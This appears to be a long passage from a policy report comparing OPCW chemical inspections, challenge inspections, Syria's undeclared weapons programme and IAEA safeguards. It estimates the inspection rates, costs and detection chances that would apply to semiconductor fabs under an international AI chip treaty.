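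The group also wanted the OPCW to stop spending effort on plants of little relevance. It suggested that producers of methanol, urea, soap, and food and drink, among others, no longer have to be declared. If exemptions removed 1,000 of the 4,441 inspectable OCPFs, the same 137 visits would raise the chance of detecting a violation at a remaining plant over five years from 7.5 to 9.6 percent. The gain is modest, and if an exempt plant switched to something more dangerous, the OPCW would depend on the owner to report the change.

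The group also criticised how the OPCW used what it already knew. Its planning staff held the results of all past inspections, but inspection teams mainly saw information about the site they were visiting. The group contrasted this with the IAEA, which combines information from many sources to judge a country's nuclear programme as a whole. Sharing results from similar plants might raise d at little cost, since inspectors would better recognise what was unusual. The Director-General at the time agreed with the group's report and recommendations.

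### What clean inspections can prove

Inspectors recorded no uncertainties at any of the OCPFs they visited in 2024. This is useful evidence about the plants they visited. Someone who put the chance that one of these plants was violating the treaty at 1 percent should lower it to about 0.5 percent after a clean inspection, if d is 0.5. The clean results provide little evidence about any particular plant among the 97 percent of OCPFs that inspectors did not visit.

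The results also limit how common violations could be. Suppose the 137 plants were a simple random sample and a visit always exposed a violation. If 95 of the 4,441 plants were violating the treaty, inspectors would still have a 5 percent chance of finding nothing. If a visit exposed a violation only half the time (d = 0.5), they would have the same chance of finding nothing with about 190 violating plants. At that detection rate, one year of clean inspections supports 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 190 OCPFs, or 4 percent, were violating the treaty.

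Ten such years would reduce the number to about 19, if violations were equally common throughout and inspectors did not keep missing them for the same reason. Ruling out a single violator is much harder. If just one OCPF were violating the treaty, a year of inspections at the 2024 rate would have a 98.5 percent chance of missing it.

The IAEA limits its conclusions to what its evidence supports. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency concluded for 2024 that nuclear material in "selected facilities" in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had stayed in peaceful activities or had left safeguards as the agreements allow. The IAEA draws its "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, only where it has wider legal powers and has found no sign of diversion or undeclared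 activity. A similarly limited conclusion about OCPFs in 2024 would cover the 137 that inspectors visited, not the other 4,300.

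## Looking for sites and activities that nobody declared

The OPCW chooses which plants to inspect by lottery from those that governments have declared. A plant missing from that list cannot be selected, so these inspections have no chance of detecting a violation there, however good they are. Even if member states paid for annual visits to all 4,441 declared OCPFs, inspectors would learn nothing about an undeclared workshop inside an army barracks.

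Suppose four in five violators use secret sites and the rest misuse declared plants. If each visit has a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation at a declared plant (d = 0.5), yearly visits would catch 97 percent of the violations at declared plants within five years, but only 19 percent of all violations. At the 2024 inspection rate, the overall figure would be 1.5 percent. The four-in-five share is invented, but more inspections would probably raise the true share, because they make declared plants riskier for violators without making secret sites any riskier.

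A site may be undeclared for innocent reasons. The owner may never have heard of the treaty, or the plant may be too small to need declaring, such as one that makes 25 tonnes of a phosphorus compound a year. Routine inspections can find undeclared activities at declared sites, but inspectors need a different legal power to look anywhere else.

### The challenge inspection

Any member state can request a short-notice inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not. Gade (2013), a former OPCW chief inspector, calls this the most significant aspect of the treaty. The requesting state has to describe the suspected violation and identify the site. Under Article IX of the treaty, states should first try to resolve their doubts by exchanging information, but they can request an inspection at any time (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article IX*).

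The inspected state has no right to refuse. Only the Executive Council can stop the inspection, and only if three-quarters of all its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. That takes 31 of the 41 members, and neither the requesting state nor the inspected state can take part in the decision. A few powerful allies would therefore not be enough for a state to block an inspection.

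The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces the detailed rules. Only inspectors the Director-General has specially designated for the task may take part. The main deadlines are:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours after the Council receives the request | The Council's last chance to stop the inspection |
| 12 hours before the team lands | The Director-General must have told the Council and the inspected state where the site is |
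| 12 hours after the team lands | The inspected state must start recording all vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 hours after the team lands | The inspected state must have brought the team to the edge of the site |
| 108 hours after the team lands | The inspected state must have let the team inside |
| 84 hours after the inspection starts | The inspection ends, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |

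Most of the time between the inspectors' landing and their entry is for negotiating the perimeter, the boundary of the area to be inspected. The inspected state can take up to 120 hours to let inspectors in after learning the location, which is as long as the minimum notice for an OCPF inspection. But the inspectors are outside the site for much of that time, and they can watch the exits, check departing vehicles and take samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. They may not search people or private cars, so somebody could still drive away with a small flask, but moving a reactor would be much harder.

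Managed access applies inside the site, as it does at an ordinary plant. The inspected state must allow as much access as it can, taking into account any constitutional protections for property and against searches. The accusing state may propose an observer, but the inspected state can refuse to admit them.

### Why no state has requested one

According to the OPCW, no state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, more than 28 years after the treaty took effect. The OPCW still trains for them.

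One explanation is that requests are politically risky, since each one accuses another government of a grave violation. That can't be the full explanation, because governments have made such accusations anyway. The US State Department has accused Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria of violating the treaty in its compliance reports, and Cuba has accused the United States of violating it at the Guantanamo Bay naval base. Neither government followed up with a request.

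Fear of a false alarm fits these cases better. Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that a building hides a weapons workshop, and an inspection would find the workshop half the time if it exists. The inspection then has a 60 percent chance of finding nothing. Even then, the accuser should still be 67 percent sure, but the accused could present the result as proof of innocence. The accuser would also have named a building that it may know about only from an informant or an intercepted call. If the Council decided that the request was abusive, it could consider making the accuser pay for the inspection.

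Governments may also fear retaliation. A country that requests an inspection of a rival's military base could soon face a request to open its own defence laboratory. Nobody has tested how much this fear matters, so its importance is hard to judge.

Governments have other ways to pursue a suspicion. They can ask the OPCW for help on their own territory, as Ukraine has done. The OPCW had made three technical assistance visits there by March 2026, and its laboratories confirmed the riot control agent CS in samples from the battlefield. States can also discuss a suspicion with each other under Article IX, as the states concerned have done over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war. The Director-General told the Council in March that the Secretariat "has no authority to act on its own initiative" in such a situation.

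These channels explain why nobody used a challenge inspection in some of the best-known cases, but they are a poor substitute for one. Most of them begin only after somebody reports an attack, or need an invitation from the host country. They would not get inspectors into a secret factory in an unwilling country before anyone had used its products.

The power to request an inspection may deter violators even if no government uses it, but after nearly three decades without a request, violators have little reason to expect one. Suppose other governments have a 20 percent chance of learning about a secret site within five years, would request an inspection in 10 percent of those cases, and inspectors would find the violation half the time. The chance of detection would be 1 percent. If governments requested an inspection in 50 percent of those cases, it would be 5 percent. These figures are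 invented, but they suggest that governments' willingness to request inspections matters as much as the inspectors' skill.

### Syria's false declaration

Syria has been the most important test of how the OPCW deals with a false declaration. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria joined the treaty within weeks, under the threat of American air strikes. It declared more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents and 26 locations. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the weapons Syria had declared.

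The OPCW was never able to confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. In 2014 a special team began comparing it with documents, interviews and samples. By the end of 2024 the team had raised 26 issues with the Syrian government and resolved only seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

Under this pressure, Syria amended its declaration 20 times. According to the OPCW, the amendments added a production facility, four research and development facilities, work on six more chemical warfare agents, and a substantial amount of munitions. The inspectors uncovered a good deal through patient questioning, even though the government was trying to mislead them.

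The inspectors also had unusually strong rights. A Council decision from September 2013 let them visit any site that a member state linked to the weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit was unwarranted. This was close to a standing challenge inspection, so it reduced the need for a formal request. After 2016, they were supposed to inspect two sites of Syria's main weapons research centre twice a year, with access to every room. They had completed 11 rounds by November 2024. They found the unexplained Schedule 2 chemical during one round, but the visits did not lead them to weapons stored elsewhere.

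Syrian forces meanwhile kept using chemical weapons, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) discusses making a formal request after the April 2018 attack in Douma, which killed about 43 people, and calls this step "uncharted territory". In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights under the treaty.

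A formal request for a challenge inspection might have achieved little more. Throughout 2024 the Syrian government refused to admit the OPCW team that identifies the perpetrators of attacks, and it might have refused challenge inspectors too. Refusing them would have been a violation, but other governments would still have had to agree on a response.

### After the government fell

President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government promised to cooperate. OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the weapons programme, on top of the 26 declared ones. By May 2026 the teams had visited more than 20, and found that at least four might have to be declared. Barrels buried at one site contained two chemical warfare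 agents. The authorities also handed over 37 boxes of documents with more than 57,000 pages.

The work has been slow and dangerous. OPCW staff left Syria on 17 March 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and resumed their visits that spring. Israeli air strikes on chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall may have destroyed evidence as well as weapons. At their pace of about 20 locations in 14 months, inspectors would need more than four years for the rest.

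The biggest discovery came in May 2026, when a team found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several sites. The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that some of the rockets were the same type as those used in Ghouta. In June Syria amended its declaration again, adding another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting in September.

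The Council restored Syria's rights in July. The original condition, set in 2021, required Syria to first complete everything the Council had demanded in 2020. Syria had not done so, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), which noted that 19 of the 26 issues were still open on 29 June. The Council seems to have rewarded cooperation before inspectors could confirm the result. This may encourage other new governments to come forward, but it weakens the original condition.

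The destruction of the 42 aerial bombs in August was the first that the OPCW had verified in Syria's case since 2014. In November, the Syrian state news agency reported that Syria had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*). Voluntary contributions cover the expected cost of the OPCW's work in Syria through 2027, but the pause in its operations from 1 December could cause delays.

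Nobody knows how much of Syria's chemical weapons program remains undeclared. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) quotes Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, as doubting that a "100-percent accurate declaration" will ever be possible. Even a cooperative government may not know everything its predecessor hid.

### What Syria means for industry inspections

Syria's secret programme is weak evidence of how well routine industry inspections work, because the government ran it, partly on military bases, and neither the A15 score nor the lottery was designed to find it. A private company that wanted to make nerve agent would usually have to hide it from the police and tax officials as well as the OPCW.

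Inspectors worked out early on that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but for more than a decade they could not find many of the missing items. To find them, they needed witnesses, documents and free movement, which only Syria's new government would provide. Something similar happened in Libya, which joined the treaty in 2004 and declared a stockpile. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new authorities found undeclared shells and bombs filled with sulfur mustard.

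Two cases are too few to estimate how often governments hide weapons, and they are unrepresentative because both came to light after the government fell. A stable government hiding a stockpile it has never used would not appear in such a count. The cases do show that a large undeclared programme can exist alongside years of inspections at declared sites.

### How the IAEA looks for undeclared activity

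In 1991, after the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site the agency had been inspecting for years. The agency's standard agreements already allowed "special inspections" beyond declared sites, but these are politically difficult. When the agency demanded one at two sites in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

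The agency made its demand because its routine measurements and samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Material accountancy can thus provide clues to hidden activity elsewhere, an advantage the OPCW lacks at OCPFs.

Governments responded to the Iraqi case with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement whose standard text dates from 1997. A state that adopts it has to declare much more than its nuclear material. The declaration covers uranium mines, research related to nuclear fuel, factories that make centrifuge parts, every building on a nuclear site, and exports of specialised equipment. The agency can compare these entries with each other and with outside information. If a factory declares centrifuge parts that no declared plant has received, inspectors have a reason to ask where they went. (Sales of specialised equipment could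 give similar clues to a secret fab.)

The protocol also lets inspectors visit more places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a nuclear site where they are already working. No other government has to accuse the state first. However, access is narrower than in a challenge inspection. At an undeclared location, inspectors may initially only take environmental samples, and a state that cannot provide access can offer a nearby location instead. About 140 states have the protocol in force, whereas all 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention are subject to challenge inspections. States can also stop applying the protocol, as Iran did in February 2021.

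Environmental sampling is probably the agency's most powerful technical tool. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for uranium particles around a thousandth of a millimetre across. A single particle can show how far somebody enriched the uranium, sometimes years afterwards, but it doesn't always show who did it. When inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003, Iran said they came from imported centrifuge parts, and the agency later judged this broadly plausible for most of them.

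Chemical traces can also reveal undeclared activity, as the buried barrels in Syria showed. Some breakdown products of nerve agents persist in soil for years, but inspectors have to be in roughly the right place to collect them. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol allows sampling across a wide area to look for unknown nuclear sites, but the agency's Board of Governors would have to approve it first.

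Satellite images and tips from governments and others can narrow the search. An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and American, British and French intelligence had found a second plant, at Fordow, before Iran told the IAEA about it in 2009. But tips can be wrong or dishonest. In 2003 the agency found that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Satellite images show only a building's outside, and a small chemical workshop may look like any other workshop.

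Syria also shows the limits of the nuclear tools. It had a standard safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, and the IAEA did not discover the reactor it was building at Dair Alzour. Israel bombed the building in September 2007, and the United States gave the agency its intelligence about the site the following April. Inspectors visited in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the ruins, and still found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused further access to the site, and the IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that the building had very likely been a reactor.

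## Planning inspections of a few hundred fabs on the chemical model

A chip treaty would need a list of declared fabs before inspections could begin, and the length of that list would depend on which fabs the treaty covers. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, lists 1,612 fabs and production lines worldwide in its *World Fab Forecast* (2026), including 150 that have not started volume production. Most of them have little to do with AI. The OECD's *The chip landscape* counts 1,433 fabs, and 475 of them can make chips that control electric power in products such as cars and chargers. Only 48 can make advanced logic chips, which include AI processors, and 79 can make standard memory chips.

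A treaty could use wafer size as its declaration threshold, much as the CWC uses tonnages. According to the OECD, all advanced logic and memory fabs today use 300-millimetre wafers. The world had 167 operating 300-millimetre fabs at the end of 2022, and Evertiq's *13 new 300mm wafer fabs being brought online in 2023* reported a forecast of more than 230 by 2027. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) tracks 424, but that includes pilot lines, planned fabs and closed ones. The calculations below assume 300 fabs, a round number between that forecast and SEMI's count.

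The OECD publishes wafer capacity for each economy instead of a list of fabs because its data suppliers limit what it can disclose. Dividing each economy's capacity by the average capacity of an advanced logic fab, about 32,000 wafers a month, gives a rough count of its fabs.

| Location | Advanced logic capacity (300 mm wafers a month) | Share | Estimated fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 690,000 | 45% | 22 |
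| United States | 370,000 | 24% | 12 |
| China | 170,000 | 11% | 5 |
| Everywhere else, including South Korea | 300,000 | 20% | 9 |
| World | 1.5 million | 100% | 48 |

Taiwan may have fewer but larger fabs than this method suggests, and the OECD warns that its data probably understate China's capacity. If companies build everything they have planned, advanced logic capacity will grow by about 74 percent in the United States and 30 percent in Taiwan.

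Only some of the 48 fabs can make the best AI processors. Chipmakers label their processes in nanometres, with lower numbers for more advanced processes, and the OECD's advanced group includes everything below 20. Today's leading AI processors come from processes below 6 nanometres, which need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns. The Taiwanese company TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity at 3 and 5 nanometres, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. But a treaty that covered only EUV fabs would be too narrow, because older machines can also make powerful AI processors. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI processor of the early 2020s, was made with them on a 7-nanometre process.

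The treaty should also cover development lines. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* notes that Intel began making chips with its newest process on development lines in Oregon in November 2025, before its production lines in Arizona did.

### Four violations

The table compares how well two kinds of inspection would work against four violations. A chemical-style inspection is an announced visit of a day or two that checks the site against its declaration. Enrichment-style safeguards are repeated counts, with seals and cameras in place between visits.

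| Violation | Chemical-style visit | Enrichment-style safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A declared fab makes banned chips | Unlikely to show it if the fab has notice | Counting alone would miss it; random samples and control of the masks would probably show it |
| A fab under-reports its output | Only with full access to records | Likely to show missing wafers, but not a false count of working chips unless inspectors also watch testing |
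| A fab moves lithography machines away | Would show it at the next visit | Would show it within days |
| A government runs a secret fab | Would not show it | Would not show it directly, but missing machines could be a clue |

The hypothetical phone-chip fab described earlier has about 60,000 wafers, or three months' production, on its floor at any time. It secretly uses 2 percent of them, or 1,200 wafers, for AI processors. Fabs move wafers in carriers that hold 25 each, so the banned wafers would fill 48 of the fab's 2,400 carriers. Inspectors who opened 34 carriers at random would have an even chance of finding at least one of the 48. If they opened about 145, the chance would be 95 percent.

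Inspectors would also have to identify the chips they found. A wafer of phone processors carries several hundred small chips, while a wafer of the largest AI processors carries around 60, so anyone can tell them apart by looking. But a careful violator could split each AI processor into several small chips and join them during packaging. Inspectors would then have to compare the circuits with the declared design or send samples to a laboratory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that independent specialists can work out much of a chip's performance by taking it apart.

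Giving fabs the 120 hours' notice that OCPFs get would badly weaken inspections. A fab couldn't finish the banned wafers in five days, but it could take the 48 carriers away in a van. The fab's software would still have a record of them unless someone had falsified it, but OCPF inspectors can see records only if the government agrees. Enrichment-style accounts would miss the banned chips for a different reason, which is that they take the place of permitted ones, so the number of wafers still adds up. Inspectors could close this gap by monitoring the masks, because every design needs its own set of dozens. If cameras covered the mask store and inspectors had a register of its contents, an undeclared design would be hard to print.

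Wafer accounts are much better at showing that a fab has hidden part of its output. Suppose a fab begins the year with 70,000 wafers in storage and on the production line, buys 240,000 blank wafers, ships 225,000 and scraps 10,000. It should have 75,000 left. If inspectors count only 70,000, the missing 5,000 could have produced 200,000 AI processors, assuming 40 of the 60 chips on each wafer work. Unlike uranium, wafers can be counted one by one, so measurement error cannot explain the gap.

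A violator would therefore look for ways to cheat that leave the wafer count intact. One is to report good wafers as scrap. If the fab did this with 1 percent of its 240,000 wafers, it could make 96,000 undeclared AI processors a year, so inspectors would want to count the scrap and see it destroyed. Another is to lie about how many chips work. A fab with permission to make AI processors could report 30 working chips per wafer when it had 40. At 5,000 wafers a month, it would gain 50,000 undeclared processors a month. Inspectors would have to monitor the fab's chip testing to catch this.

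Inspectors could also compare the fab's figures with those of its suppliers and customers. AI processors need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large quantities, and TSMC controls nearly all of the capacity for packaging the memory with the processors in the leading designs. Epoch AI tried to make such a comparison from public information, but could not assign about 38 percent of the memory supply in the last quarter of 2024 to the four chip designers it tracks, which is consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling. Inspectors with the suppliers' shipping records could do much better, although they would still have to find out who had bought the rest.

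Lithography machines are the easiest to check. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all the EUV machines, and each is about the size of a bus. If the declaration listed them by serial number, inspectors on an ordinary chemical-style visit could hardly overlook a missing one. With one visit a year on a random date, they would notice the loss after six months on average, compared with about 32 years at the OCPF rate. A camera or a seal would shorten the delay to days. But the new owner would need a clean room and months of installation work before using the machine, so finding out somewhat later might still be soon enough. The older machines that can make 7-nanometre chips would be harder to track, because many ordinary fabs use the same type. According to the OECD, processes at 40 nanometres and below depend on that type.

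Inspections of declared fabs would not directly reveal a secret one. But governments would have a better chance of finding a secret fab than a secret chemical workshop, because an advanced fab costs billions of dollars and depends on a few suppliers for its machines. SEMI's analysts added 14 fabs and lines to their list between June and the third quarter of 2026, working mostly from companies' announcements and filings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that building a covert chip supply chain would be very difficult, and that rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. That judgement seems sound for a new fab with EUV machines, but it is less safe for a state that already has older machines and an industry that outsiders find hard to observe.

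### Chemical inspection rates at 300 fabs

The first three plans in the table apply the OPCW's 2024 inspection rates to 300 fabs. In the fourth, inspectors visit every fab once a year, for as long as the average Schedule 2 inspection. The costs use the earlier estimate of €9,100 per inspector-day, and the last column assumes that inspectors have a 50% chance of finding a violation on each visit if there is one.

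| Plan | Visits a year | Inspector-days a year | Compared with the OPCW's 2,223 in 2024 | Cost a year | Chance of catching a violation within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCPF rate | 9 | 77 | 3% | €0.7 million | 7.5% |
| Schedule 2 rate | 55 | 990 | 45% | €9 million | 38% |
| Schedule 1 rate | 118 | 2,450 | 110% | €22 million | 66% |
| Yearly 18-day visit | 300 | 5,400 | 243% | €49 million | 97% |

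Inspecting fabs at the OCPF rate would take almost no effort, but most violators could ignore the inspections. Inspecting them at the Schedule 2 rate would take less than half of the OPCW's current effort and would miss most violations for at least five years.

Five years is also too long for chips. The hypothetical fab would have 960,000 undeclared AI processors by then, and even if inspectors visited every year, it would probably have more than 100,000 before anyone caught it.

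An inspectorate for 300 fabs could visit all of them every year, which the OPCW cannot do with its thousands of OCPFs. The visits would take 40 percent as many days in the field as the IAEA currently spends. They would cost €49 million, less than 0.05 percent of the $149 billion that SEMI expects companies to spend on equipment for 300-millimetre fabs in 2026. Visiting only the 48 advanced logic fabs each year, at 18 inspector-days per visit, would take 864 inspector-days.

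Under a chip treaty, inspectors could therefore visit the most important fabs without selecting them by lottery. They would still want to randomly choose the dates of their visits, the wafer carriers they open and the machines they check.

### Why a cap on visits would hurt more

The Chemical Weapons Convention caps visits to a country at three a year plus 5 percent of its number of sites. Under the same cap, a country with 60 fabs could receive at most 6 visits a year, so the average fab would have a 10 percent chance of a visit each year. If each visit had a 50 percent chance of detecting an ongoing violation, the chance of catching a violating fab within five years would be 23 percent. A country with a single fab could receive up to three visits a year.

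In the chemical industry, this cap moves some visits from large countries to the many small ones. The chip industry has few small countries to receive them, because five economies have nearly 90 percent of the world's wafer capacity. In the extreme case of five countries with 60 fabs each, the cap would allow 30 visits a year worldwide. Inspecting at the Schedule 2 rate would take 55 visits a year, and inspecting every fab yearly would take 300. Taiwan, with an estimated 22 advanced logic fabs and almost half of the capacity, could receive four visits a year to those fabs.

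The number of inspections would also depend on whether the treaty counted sites or fabs. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* describes nine TSMC sites with dozens of fabs between them. If the treaty counted sites, a country with 60 fabs at ten sites could receive only three visits.

A chip treaty could protect governments from harassment by limiting the inspection effort at each fab, as the IAEA's standard agreement does for nuclear facilities. This would be less harmful than a national cap on inspections. The CWC also offers a precedent, since its national cap does not cover Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites.

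### A mixed plan

The plan below divides an assumed 300 fabs into three tiers and treats each differently. The first two tiers use the OECD's counts for advanced logic and memory, and the third contains the remaining 173 fabs.

| Tier | Fabs | Inspections | Visits a year | Inspector-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced logic | 48 | A full stocktake of 18 inspector-days and four surprise visits of three inspector-days at every fab, with cameras and seals in between | 240 | 1,440 |
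| 2. Memory | 79 | A lottery that selects about half of the fabs each year, for 10 inspector-days | 40 | 400 |
| 3. Other 300 mm fabs | 173 | A lottery that selects about a tenth each year, for 8 inspector-days | 17 | 136 |
| Follow-up at any fab | | Visits to resolve anomalies | As needed | 200 |
| Total | 300 | | About 300 | 2,176 |

Inspecting the fabs would take slightly fewer days a year than the OPCW spent on industry inspections in 2024. At €9,100 a day, that would cost about €20 million a year, plus cameras, seals and people to review the recordings.

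Three inspectors would spend a day on a surprise visit to a tier 1 fab. If checking a carrier took ten minutes, they could open 34 in under six hours, which would give them an even chance of finding the phone-chip fab's banned wafers. Over four such visits, inspectors would have a 94 percent chance of finding a violation that continued all year. During the stocktake, they would have time to open 145 carriers. Small batches are much harder to find. Ten thousand AI processors need only 250 wafers, or ten carriers, which would spend about three months on the factory floor. Inspectors who made a surprise visit during those months would have about a 13 percent chance of finding one of those carriers. Governments worried about quantities that small would have to rely on the cameras at the mask store and the test stage.

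If inspectors found no problems in tier 1 for a year, the inspectorate could say that it had accounted for the declared wafers, masks and lithography machines, and that the sampled chips matched their declared designs. It could not rule out a small undetected batch or say how buyers were using the chips.

In tier 2, inspectors would mainly check how much high-bandwidth memory each fab makes and where it goes. They would need to look less at what else these fabs could produce, since the OECD found that more than 88 percent of them make no other type of chip. If a visit revealed a false declaration half the time, the chance of catching one within five years would be 76 percent. The inspectorate could vouch for the fabs it had visited that year, and for the others only to the extent that their figures agreed with those of the packaging plants.

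Inspectors would visit tier 3 fabs to confirm that nobody had installed equipment for advanced chips. Such equipment is hard to hide, so a visit might reveal it 90 percent of the time, but if one fab in ten were selected each year, the chance of finding it within five years would be about 38 percent. A year without findings would provide no direct evidence about the nine tenths of fabs that were not visited. The inspectorate could not claim, in any tier, that undeclared fabs did not exist. To support that claim, governments would need something like the CWC's challenge inspection and the will to use it.

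A treaty could go further and station inspectors permanently at the most important fabs. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. If each inspector worked 220 days a year, that one factory took 6,600 inspector-days a year, three times the total for the mixed plan. A fab might need a smaller team, and one team could cover several fabs at the same site. Three resident inspectors at each of TSMC's nine sites would work about 5,900 days a year and could cover dozens of fabs.

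### Where the chemical comparison fails

There are more than 90 "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs) for every advanced logic fab. They are spread over 80 countries, and many belong to companies that would struggle to spare staff to escort inspectors for days. Fab owners can afford this, but they have more to lose if a visitor learns their methods. They would probably object more to what inspectors could see than to the number of visits, so the managed access rules would be harder to negotiate than the budget.

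One missed violator could also do much more harm with chips than with chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning AI training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. It would also ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI processors outside monitored facilities. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations. The roughly 40 working chips from a single wafer could do it in 19 months, and the 16,000 that the hypothetical fab hides each month could do it in about 35 hours, if their owner had the power supply and network to run them together. Under a treaty this strict, a fab inspectorate would have to notice if a single wafer went missing. An undeclared batch of nerve agent could kill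 many people, but it would not give its owner a lasting advantage that grew with each month of production, as a stock of AI processors might.

The two industries also differ in how easily inspectors can tell lawful from unlawful output. An OCPF inspector who finds sarin has found a violation, because nobody may make it there. Under a treaty that limited the number of AI processors made each year, the 50,000th chip might be legal and the identical 50,001st illegal, so inspectors would need accurate counts, as they do for uranium. If the treaty instead banned designs above a certain performance, inspectors would be looking for something that should not be present at all, and their work would be closer to the OPCW's.

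Fab inspectors could count masks, lithography machines and finished processors by serial number, as well as wafers, which would give them a great advantage over chemical inspectors. But rules for fabs would become outdated sooner. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the CWC's procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Chip designs also change quickly, so a performance limit that covers every important processor today might miss a cheaper design, or a group of small chips, two years later. Rules for counting wafers and machines would need less revision.

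### What AI treaty proposals recommend

Most proposals that discuss fabs treat them as one point in a longer chain of control over chips. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to track new AI chips from the factory to monitored data centres to prevent smuggling. They rely on the supply chain having few companies to make this practical. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists on-site inspections to check that a fab makes only authorised designs or stays within a limit on the number of chips. It also suggests watching for new fabs being built and, if governments agree to close some, using satellite images and electricity data to confirm that they have stopped. A closed fab would be far easier to verify than a working one, because inspectors would not have to tell one product from another.

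Scher and Thiergart's plan combines inspectors with permanent monitoring and includes cameras, employee interviews and stock audits. They rate it as highly feasible within a year, assuming political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but report low confidence in most of their estimates. The technology seems ready, since fabs already track every wafer. They leave open the political question of whether TSMC or a Chinese chipmaker would admit foreign inspectors with cameras.

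The proposal that draws most directly on the OPCW comes from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whose work grew out of a research event at Uppsala University in April 2026. They recommend a new organisation with the OPCW's institutional form, mainly because of how the OPCW involves industry. The new organisation would get its information mainly from continuous monitoring, using data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, rather than from inspections. Inspectors would visit when the data showed an anomaly or a member state asked, and would make routine visits only to the most important facilities.

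They base this on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution about ten times as often as treaties between two states, and these institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The figures show what treaty drafters chose but don't measure how many violations the inspectors caught. They support a neutral inspectorate better than they support the order of the layers. The stronger reasons for continuous monitoring at a fab are the three-month production time and the small size of a dangerous batch. Export and electricity data would reveal neither, so the monitoring would have to take place inside the fab.

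The Uppsala proposal would also let anomalies in the data trigger a challenge inspection automatically. According to the proposal, states tend not to request one when the suspected violator has a powerful ally, as happened with Syria. An automatic trigger would remove the need for an accuser, but it would have to be accurate. If a system checked 300 fabs every month and raised a false alarm 1 percent of the time, it would cause 36 needless inspections a year. At 18 inspector-days each, these would take 648 days, more than three times the mixed plan's reserve, and governments might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

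Other writers prefer the nuclear model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), by Haydn Belfield, proposes an international AI agency that can carry out inspections, and a separate agreement on secure chips. Belfield calls the IAEA's monitoring the gold standard in arms control but expects AI monitoring to take a long time to reach that level. His reason is that governments agreed on the model for the IAEA's current inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after the agency's founding. Chip companies could cause further delay because they have trade secrets to protect. In the 1990s, American drug companies with similar concerns lobbied against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons, and that treaty still has no inspectorate.

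Andersson Sundén and colleagues doubt that the IAEA or the OPCW could take on the work, and they oppose giving it to the IAEA. They note that inspectors at both bodies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The gap is probably smaller for the process engineers a fab inspectorate would need, but chipmakers would still compete for them. The OPCW also makes most of its staff leave after seven years, and a fab inspectorate with the same rule would lose people it had trained to read a fab's records.

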